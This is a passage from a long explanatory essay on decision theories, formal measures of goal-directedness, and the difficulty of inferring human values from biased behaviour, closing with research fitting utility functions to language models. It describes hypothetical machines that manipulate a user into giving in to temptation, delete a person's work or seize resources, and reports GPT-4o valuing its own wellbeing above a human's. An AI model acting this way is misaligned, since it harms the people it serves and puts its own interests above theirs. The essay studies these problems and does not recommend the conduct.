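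The practical danger to the people who built the original machine is the same under either description. A blackmailer with the old code can exploit the successor, and the successor won't fix the problem because it doesn't regard it as one. Nesov's description makes clear that the loss is permanent. He wrote that an AI can only stop losing ground by becoming reflectively consistent and can't recover what it has lost. Soares and Fallenstein's description is a better guide to prevention because it shows builders that giving a machine the right preferences isn't enough if it has the wrong decision theory.

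### One line of mathematics

A critic of TDT on LessWrong thought the CDT agent's successor was good enough. The critic argued that a CDT agent can solve Newcomb's problem by rewriting itself, as long as it moves first. The critic also argued that one line of mathematics can define a CDT agent, while nobody had shown how to do that for TDT, and that it was odd to call CDT ugly if TDT was so much longer.

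Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a suitable line for CDT:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The agent chooses the act that maximizes this sum.

Yudkowsky had in fact written down a line for TDT in August 2009, in his reply to Drescher. The agent chooses the act A that maximises

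Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O and the box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". UDT 1.0 is shorter still. In Demski and colleagues' notation, the response to an observation o is

π*(o) = argmax E(u | π*(o) = a)

This means choosing the act a with the highest expected utility, calculated from the agent's original beliefs on the supposition that its policy responds to o with a.

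So TDT and UDT can also be written in one line, but none of these formulas is a runnable program. Joyce's formula takes the hypotheses K as given, and another commenter replied to the critic that CDT is short only because someone else has to supply the consequences of each act. Yudkowsky admitted that an algorithm for computing his formula would be hard to write down, because it would have to work out the causal structure of the world, including which events depend on the result of the agent's computation.

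Soares and Fallenstein tried to fill this gap with a version of UDT, about seven lines long, that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a policy whose adoption provably leads to that outcome, and it returns the first one it finds. In a simplified Retro Blackmail problem, the best outcome is losing nothing. The program finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it finds one for refusing, because the blackmailer's copy of the agent would refuse too. It therefore returns "refuse" without needing to be told where in the world its copies are.

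This comes closer to a complete definition than the one-line formulas, but it has serious faults. It needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it doesn't handle chance. It can also give wrong answers for very simple agents. For example, a program might always output "low" in a setting where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. The program provably never outputs "medium", and in logic a false assumption implies anything, including that outputting "medium" would yield 3. The search may then select "medium". Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory version of UDT exists yet.

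Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's later version of the idea behind TDT. A CDT agent asks which physical act would cause the best outcome, while an FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would. To answer, the FDT agent needs to know what else in the world depends on the same procedure.

The later work therefore answers the complaint about one line, but it doesn't show that TDT is as short as CDT when both are written out in full, and Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it isn't. Both theories need a model of the world that identifies the agent's choice, which is already difficult when the agent is a collection of transistors that may overheat during heavy computation. UDT also needs a way to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even in another programming language, and to determine what the agent's choice implies for programs that only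 resemble that algorithm.

Son of CDT avoids most of that extra length, because it only adds a date to CDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as always doing what would have been best according to the causal reasoning available at the time of the rewrite. The critic doubted that the cases where it fails would come up, and could fairly call it the simpler design. Yudkowsky's examples of such cases were alien AIs that might want to cooperate or to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein give a less exotic one, in which an AI plays a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate and are also the people most likely to have kept its original code.

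## Using simplicity to decide whether a system has preferences at all

Yudkowsky didn't want a notion of preference so loose that it covers ripples in a pond, while Nesov wanted a theory that applies even to a petunia or the Sun. A theory can satisfy both if it allows the conclusion that some systems have no preferences. The indicator function rules out that conclusion because it assigns every system a preference.

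The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a standard, based on usefulness, for deciding whether a system has preferences. People predict one another by treating each other as rational agents with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*. He thinks beliefs are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, but physicists take it seriously because it is useful. Dennett also defines his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which has an exact location but is of no use to anyone. Saying that a pond prefers its own ripples seems similarly useless.

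Dennett makes "useful" more precise with pictures of 900 dots. Each picture shows five black bars with some random noise. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions at 10 bits each takes little more than 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so describing the bars still saves some bits. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, it saves none. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description.

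A goal can save bits in the same way. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out about 90% of a chess opponent's legal moves. That takes 3.3 bits off the description of each move, or about 130 bits over 40 moves. The total saving has to exceed the length of a description of chess and of wanting to win, but the same description covers every game the opponent plays.

Any policy would pass this test if we could describe it with a one-word name. Dennett rules this out by requiring a description to belong to a general system. The name "Picture F" is short when there are only six pictures, but a system that can name every possible picture needs names of up to 900 bits.

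Some of Dennett's readers thought he was still too generous, because he would take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which we can legitimately attribute beliefs and wants only when doing so connects episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, a cat may scratch at the door, cry at its owner and squeeze through a window, and "it wants to go out" connects all three. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because we can see what its actions have in common without mentioning wants, since it switches on the heating whenever the room is cold.

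### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. It starts from a record of what a system observed and did, and compares two families of explanation. A *device* is a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An *agent* is a goal together with a planner that usually picks the best act for that goal but sometimes slips. Let D be the average probability that the devices give to the recorded acts, and A the average that the agents give. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

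P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Their devices responded to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. These two inputs can combine in 24 ways, with four possible moves in response to each, so there are about 280 trillion exact rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each family's probability, so a lower number means a more probable family.

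| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

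The trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, so a system doesn't have to act perfectly to count as an agent. But the result in the fifth row depends on letting agents change goals partway. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and did worse than the device explanation.

In the last row, the triangle has a 92% probability of being a device. But guessing each move with a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, which is better than both families. The calculation only shows which of the two explanations is less bad.

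I would be equally careful with the wall-follower.

None of the four goals is "stay beside a wall", so none of them could have explained that behaviour well. With such a goal included, the agent and device descriptions might have come out about even. Orseau and colleagues accept that they do for the thermostat, since "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as long as "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

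The grid used small, hand-picked families. A more general version would include every program and give shorter ones more weight, but then any agent is also a device, because one can write its planner and goal as a single input-output rule. The device description is longer by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed that amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow devices as well as long ones. This scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal, though the factor of two has no theoretical justification.

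### Counting the policies that would do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure that asks how hard a goal is to achieve by luck. It is part of *PreDCA*, her proposal for an AI that would identify its user and work out the user's utility function. The calculation takes the system's policy, a candidate utility function U and a way of drawing policies at random. The result is a number of bits:

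score = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U)

The first term rewards U for how rarely a random policy matches the system. The second charges for U's Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose a system makes 20 choices, each between two acts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, and we assume for now that each is equally likely.

| Utility function | Chance that a random policy does as well | Gain | Length | Score |
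|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the system's choice in all 20 cases | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| A 5-bit goal with the same unique best policy | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Values every policy equally | 1 | 0 | about 1 | about −1 |

The list is the indicator function again. Each choice added to it explains one more bit of behaviour but makes the list one bit longer, so the list saves no bits. The 5-bit goal explains the same behaviour and is 15 bits shorter, which makes it 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as probable as the list.

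Lengthening a list of acts gives it no net advantage, even when there are more than two acts to choose from. With four acts, each extra entry divides the chance of a lucky match by four, a gain of two bits, but a symbol that can name any of four acts also takes two bits. A commenter on *PreDCA* missed this second part when arguing that the list's advantage would grow without limit because each entry adds only one symbol.

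A more serious problem is that a goal can score highly just by describing what a system already does. A machine that always presses the left button could also score 15, because "prefers left" is a short goal with a unique best policy. Yudkowsky's pond scores even higher. Its surface follows a short equation that a random sequence of movements would almost never obey, so a preference for obeying it gets an enormous score. Another commenter noticed that the same thing happens with people. A utility function that rewards acting exactly like a copy of someone's brain has a long description, but its length stays fixed while the gain grows with every choice the person makes.

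That discussion suggests fixing this by making simple policies more likely to come up at random. If a policy with an n-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, the gain is roughly the length of the shortest program that does as well. The gain for "always press left" is then about equal to the length of the goal itself, and the same is true for the pond's equation and the copied brain. A system scores high only if its goal is short and only long programs can achieve it.

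Program length alone is a poor measure of difficulty in a game like chess. A program that checks every possible continuation plays perfectly and is hardly longer than the rules, so perfect play would score almost nothing. Yet no real computer could finish running that program. In one version of the measure, Kosoy also counts running time and memory, so that a goal can be easy to state and check but hard to achieve. She later concluded that length could be enough for an agent that has to learn about an open-ended world, because no program can make ideal predictions there.

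One critic objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a utility function, so a policy could never be much more complex than the goal it serves. Kosoy agreed that this is true of utility functions built this way, and said this is why they score about zero. But other utility functions can be much simpler than the policies that perform well on them.

Kosoy's measure also rules out the reversed interpretation of the woman, in which she wants to be ill and is extremely bad at it. If a system's policy is the worst one for some goal, every random policy does at least as well, so the gain is zero. But this result depends on an assumption built into the measure, that systems tend to succeed at what they want, which is not inferred from their behaviour.

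### Agents that make mistakes

In the earlier example of 20 choices, with every policy equally likely, suppose an agent has the simple 5-bit goal but gets two choices wrong. If each correct choice is worth the same amount under that goal, 211 policies do at least as well: one with no mistakes, 20 with one and 190 with two.

| Mistakes out of 20 | Policies that do at least as well | Gain | Score |
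|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 211 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60,460 | 4.1 | −0.9 |

So the flawed agent scores lower, and with six mistakes it no longer appears to have the goal. That seems reasonable if the mistakes are random.

A CDT agent's mistakes are systematic. Suppose its two mistakes are both cases of two-boxing. We can also describe the agent as a sound one whose 5-bit goal has two exceptions. Listing which two of the 20 choices are exceptions takes 7.6 bits, and the longer goal has a unique best policy, so it scores 20 − 5 − 7.6 = 7.4, almost the same as the 7.3 for a money-seeker who made two mistakes. If a 3-bit rule such as "likes two boxes near predictors" covers the exceptions, the strange goal scores 12, well above the money-seeker. In a long enough record it scores higher even if the rule takes thousands of bits, because the rule's length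 is subtracted only once while the penalty for mistakes keeps growing.

Giving simple policies more weight reverses the result. The lengths assumed earlier were 3,000 bits for CDT, 200 for the wish for money and 3,500 for the recast utility function, which contains CDT. Only a policy that chooses as CDT does can fully satisfy the recast function, but a 3,200-bit program can produce one, so the gain is at most about 3,200 bits. Subtracting the function's 3,500 bits leaves a score of at most about −300. The wish for money scores at least −200, because its gain is never negative, and it scores 3,000 if no program shorter than the CDT agent's earns as much money.

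The measure can favor the agent with a good decision theory and strange goals if all policies are equally likely, but it favors the CDT agent that wants money if policies are weighted by simplicity. Weighting by simplicity also gives a better result for the pond, which is a reason to choose it. The choice of programming language still matters, since it could erase a difference as small as 15 bits.

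Even the better version may assign people too simple a goal. A commenter on *PreDCA* compared two utility functions, one that values certain chemical states in the brain and one that values happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behaviour probably scores about equally well on both, so this version gives more weight to the chemical one, which is simpler.

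### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which doesn't require measuring the length of the goal. It takes a system's policy, an environment where other policies can be tried, and a utility function. For each achievable level of utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, and the score is how much better that policy predicts it than uniform guessing does.

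In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing 50% gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the measure counts reliable failure as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such failures a negative score instead.

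They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent starts in one corner and tries to reach another without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They scored each policy against the actual reward, and then against the best-fitting utility function over positions that a small neural network found.

| Policy | Score with the actual reward | Score with the fitted utility function |
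|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal covers one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal extended to length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 80% of the time | 0.001 | 0.10 |

In principle, the best-fitting function scores at least as high as the actual reward. The network's search isn't guaranteed to find that function, which is why the first row has 34.3 instead of at least 37.8.

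An agent that acts randomly just a tenth of the time scores 2.4 with the actual reward, while every optimal policy they tested scored above 16. This is probably because the policies used for prediction make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly longer route. The same agent scores 26.1 with the fitted function, so a flawed agent with a simple goal looks much more like an agent pursuing some other goal, as the CDT agent did when policies were equally likely.

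Extending the goal lowers the first score because more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that values only those squares describes the policy better than the actual reward does.

MacDermott and colleagues exclude the indicator function by measuring goals over things other than the system's own acts, such as its position on the grid. If utility could depend on the acts, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. They say it therefore wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. One would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a user's program runs or whether the user changes their mind. If the model is pursuing something nobody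 thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and checking which goals still predict what the system does. A mouse that wants cheese should follow the cheese when someone moves it, while a mouse that has only learned to turn left will keep turning left.

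## What is lost when human values are read off behaviour

Someone who only wants to predict a mouse's movements can use any goal that predicts them, but a machine meant to help people needs to infer what they actually want, because it will pursue whatever goal it infers. "He wants to lose" may predict a bad chess player's moves very well, but a machine that adopted this goal on his behalf would help him lose.

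In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky warned that anyone who regards people as sane maximisers with crazy preferences will extract crazy preferences. Suppose a CDT agent hires a more capable machine to play Newcomb's problem in its place. If the machine models its client as wanting money, it takes one box. If it models its client as a TDT agent that loves holding two boxes, it takes both, at an expected cost of $979,000. Both descriptions fit everything the client has ever done, but they lead to very different help.

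### Paperclips of preference

Nesov used the phrase "paperclips of preference" for goals that clearly misrepresent what people want, but that a machine could end up with if its builders started from the wrong decision theory. The phrase refers to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Its goal is compact, it never trades in circles, and its decision rule may be flawless, but it would turn everything people care about into paperclips if it could.

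An inferred utility function can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be worthless to the person it is supposed to describe.

### Five now or ten tomorrow

Suppose a woman values a reward r that is D days away at

r / (1 + 2D).

Psychologists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. On Friday she can have 5 at once or 10 on Saturday. She values the 5 at 5 and the 10 at 10/3 = 3.33, so she takes the 5. If someone asks her the previous Sunday, five days ahead, she values the 5 at 5/11 = 0.45 and the 10 at 10/13 = 0.77, so she prefers the 10.

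Someone who multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed fraction for each day of delay never changes their mind like this. If the fraction is 0.6, the 10 is always worth 1.2 times as much as the 5, however far away both are.

To make the woman consistent, let her utility depend on the day t when she chooses as well as the day s when the reward arrives:

u(r, s, t) = r / (1 + 2(s − t))

| Day she chooses | 5 on Friday | 10 on Saturday | Her choice |
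|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.45 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Thursday | 1.67 | 2 | 10 |
| Friday | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |

"10 on Saturday, chosen on Sunday" and "10 on Saturday, chosen on Friday" now count as different outcomes, so she never contradicts herself.

Now suppose that on Sunday she asks a machine with this utility function to commit her to the 10. The machine refuses, because the highest score in the table is for taking the 5 on Friday. It waits until Friday and lets her take the 5, which scores 5 instead of 0.77. The function gives higher scores to rewards that arrive soon after she chooses them, so the machine would also cancel her savings plan.

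Her choices don't even justify using the function this way, because they only show how she ranks the options on any one day. Multiplying both of Sunday's numbers by ten wouldn't change any of her choices, but the machine would then commit her to the 10. Whether it protects or defeats her plan depends on a comparison between days that can't be inferred from her behaviour.

A machine that gave her whatever she preferred each day, without comparing days, could harm her in a different way. Suppose she starts with a claim to the 5. On Sunday she would pay up to 0.31 to exchange it for the 10, and on Friday she would pay up to 1.67 to change back. If the machine charges 0.30 and 1.60, each trade is an improvement by her utility function on the day, but she ends up with the 5 she started with, less 1.90.

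Described plainly, she wants the 10 but gives in to temptation when the 5 is within reach. A machine acting on this description would hold her to Sunday's decision. To infer this description from her behaviour, the machine needs a way to tell temptation from preference.

### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve on the usual assumption that people's errors are random: adding known biases by hand or learning the biases from data.

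Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added them by hand. Their agents discount hyperbolically, with an adjustable constant in place of the woman's 2, and walk around a small map to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Her route isn't an efficient way to get either meal, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and walks the long way round to the cafe.

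Their program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which are most probable given the route. From Alice's walk it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut shop, since she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

The program can therefore conclude that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, an agent went to the donut shop on two trips and took Beth's long route to the cafe on another. The program estimated a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the long walk only as random error.

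Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges:

- They showed 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier trips on which the agent had gone straight to the cafe. Asked to rate four explanations, people gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding it for Beth's.
- Another 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Both they and the program favoured false beliefs and ordinary tastes over temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the closer donut shop was open.
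- Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

The last result is compatible with an even split. There is also no true preference to check the answers against, so agreement between the program and the judges shows only that they interpret behaviour similarly. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

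### Learning the bias from examples

Adding biases by hand can go wrong if the chosen bias is the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that assumed she discounts hyperbolically might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

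Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The researchers used a neural network that imitates planning to infer where the rewards were from how the demonstrators moved.

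In one method, the network learned how the demonstrator planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The other method had no examples with known rewards, so it started by assuming perfect planning, then adjusted its model of the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column uses exact calculation instead of a neural network and assumes the demonstrator plans almost perfectly.

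| Demonstrator | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes random errors only | Network learns from known rewards | Network learns planner and rewards together | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Perfect planner | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
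| The same, with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network to imitate planning reduced performance by more than learning the bias improved it. The table supports that for the naive discounter without random errors, where exact calculation did best despite its wrong assumption. This is partly because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, which is nearly enough information to do well. With random errors added, exact calculation fell to 47.7%, while learning from known rewards reached 98.5%.

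When the network learned the planner and the rewards together without first assuming perfect planning, it collected only 2.6% on average. Nothing in its training then indicated that the demonstrators were seeking rewards rather than avoiding them, so it could learn the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann proved always exist.

Both successful methods therefore relied on something that behaviour alone doesn't provide. One assumed that demonstrators are close to rational. The other was given what the demonstrators wanted in 7,000 cases. This was easy because Shah and colleagues had placed the rewards themselves. For a real person, somebody would have to decide what she wanted in those cases.

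### A rule that is almost right

Even a careful model of human choice will be slightly wrong, and a slight error can greatly distort the values inferred with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where every preference is reversed. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about what the person's acts lead to, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

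An observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can infer a value that a person doesn't have. Suppose a man gains 90 on entering a room, loses 10 on every later day, and values each day at 0.9 times the day before. The later losses add up to 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, so he is indifferent between entering and staying out. An observer who knows these amounts but assumes a rate of 0.91 calculates a loss of 101.1 and expects him to stay out. Seeing that he is indifferent, the observer concludes that he must get something else from the room worth 11.1. If the amounts were 10,000 times larger, this imaginary benefit would be worth about 111,000 and could outweigh everything he actually cares about.

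Under the usual model of random error, an observer can be completely wrong about how random someone's choices are and still rank all policies correctly. But with the usual models, mistakes about systematic features of how people choose can make the ranking wrong. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which matters because nobody ever observes a person's exact policy.

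These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, but then the observer has to be sure the true one is still included. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the problem with discount rates is practical.

Their 2024 analysis of misspecification left open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem. Later that year, Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* showed that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. So even if we know the discounting formula of the woman choosing between 5 and 10, we may not be able to work out from her choices which policy is best for her.

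But a known bias can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so an observer can't tell the preference from their choice. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows that they prefer it.

### Work in 2026

The problem now affects language models, because many developers train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's choices between answers as evidence of what they want. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier methods adjust for how rational people are likely to be in a given situation. If a question tends to provoke a bias, these methods give less weight to everyone's responses, including those of people who avoided the bias. The paper argues for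 assessing each response individually instead.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone using a film recommendation system. Their early choices are partly experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as preferences.

Someone who is still learning may make fewer errors over time, but *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a systematic bias never fades, however long a system observes the person. It considers users with confirmation bias, who learn sensibly from distorted experiences. For example, a man who thinks a restaurant is excellent may remember its good meals and forget the bad ones, so he keeps going back just as someone who enjoyed the food would. The paper finds that active intervention can identify biases that depend on what the user believes. One could, for instance,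 change the man's opinion of the restaurant and see whether he starts remembering the bad meals.

That improves on passive observation, but it identifies a bias only within a model that already separates what happened to the user from how the user distorted it.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* compares inferring values from behaviour to David Hume's problem of deriving what ought to be from what is, which he argued nobody can do without a further assumption. Behaviour is the "is", and the reward function that a machine should pursue is the "ought". The further assumption needed here is about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

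For the woman choosing between 5 and 10, one such assumption is that choices made well in advance show what she wants, while choices made with the reward in reach may not. Another is that a choice she later regrets was probably a mistake. These assumptions often seem to agree. In Evans and colleagues' example, a smoker who wants to quit regrets the cigarettes and would have planned not to have them. The assumptions conflict when someone regrets having planned too cautiously.

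Armstrong and Mindermann object to the idea of avoiding the choice by treating biases as sensible shortcuts for the conditions in which humans evolved. The idea assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they aren't.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that once somebody has chosen a planner and a reward function for a person, we can use them to recognise manipulation. A machine manipulates a person if it steers them into situations where they pursue their own goals badly. By this test, the machine that makes the woman wait until Friday is manipulating her if she wants the 10, but not if the utility function made to fit her behaviour is correct. An error about her values would also hide the harm from anyone using the test to check the machine.

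### Pointing at what a person would decide

One can try to point to a utility function instead of writing it down. In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that his preferences probably have no simple description, and that he certainly doesn't know one. But he can define the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. That definition fits in one sentence, just as "whoever wins the next election" is a short description of a person nobody can yet name.

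Another answer to the dispute about compactness is that human values may be far too complicated to list, yet still have a short definition that refers to a human being.

Christiano then scores acts instead of worlds, valuing each act by how good he would judge it to be after reflection. The machine then needs no decision theory of its own to turn his values into choices. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box if he would favour one-boxing after reflection.

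Like the indicator function, this utility function scores acts, but it gives high scores to acts the person would approve of instead of the acts they do. The woman's Friday choice might therefore get a low score.

Christiano considers whether the reflecting person could understand the consequences of each act well enough to judge it. He answers that they only need to be as wise as the machine, since benefits the machine doesn't foresee can't guide its choices. He is less sure whether his proposal suits the way advanced AI systems will work internally, and thinks this may be the best remaining reason to study decision theory.

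In a LessWrong discussion of this approach, a critic objected that the machine would have to act before it knew the results of the reflection, and might turn everything into computers to find out whether doing so was good. A defender replied that the machine should make its best guess about each act as it goes, and that nobody would approve of destroying the world to answer a question. That seems right if the guesses are good, but the machine has to base them on evidence about the person, and much of that evidence is behaviour. Somebody must also define "idealised" by deciding how long the person reflects, what they learn and whose arguments they hear, and these choices could affect the result.

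### Whether there is anything consistent underneath

Both remedies assume that removing a person's mistakes would leave preferences that a machine could serve. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a similar assumption in behavioural economics. When people choose inconsistently, many economists try to reconstruct what those people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and his co-authors argued that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no good reason to think such an agent exists.

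In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, the legal scholar Claire Hill (2008) illustrates a related view with a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, people form them while choosing. The woman would then have one preference when asked on Sunday and another when asked on Friday, with no third preference that would make either answer wrong.

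A machine that inferred values from behaviour alone would have no basis for choosing how to repair the traveller's circular preferences among three cities. Dropping any one of the three preferences leaves a consistent ranking, but each repair puts a different city first.

The objection is strongest for cases like these and much weaker for mistakes of fact. Someone who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed has made a mistake, even if their preferences are incomplete or inconsistent. The graduate student who misses her deadline would also call her schedule a mistake. A machine could help both of them without a utility function covering every possible choice, but it would still have to recognise the cases where no answer about what they want is correct.

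### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also fitted utility functions to 23 language models. They showed the models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and asked it in both orders, because models sometimes change their answers.

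They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts answers that weren't used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

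Larger models had more coherent preferences. Random answers would produce circular preferences over a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The models' coherent preferences were often disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model can score well on coherence whatever it values, as the paperclip maximiser would.

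GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically. If it applies the same curve whenever someone asks, it will reverse its choices as a reward gets closer, as the woman does. A test that compares each pair of outcomes at only one time can't detect this inconsistency.

Critics doubt that the fitted numbers represent values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the models could not mark two outcomes as equally good. The paper compared a model's answers about lives in the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint and on one without. The model showed noticeable preferences for some countries over others when it had no neutral option. A forced choice can therefore make a weak or accidental tendency look like a moral view.

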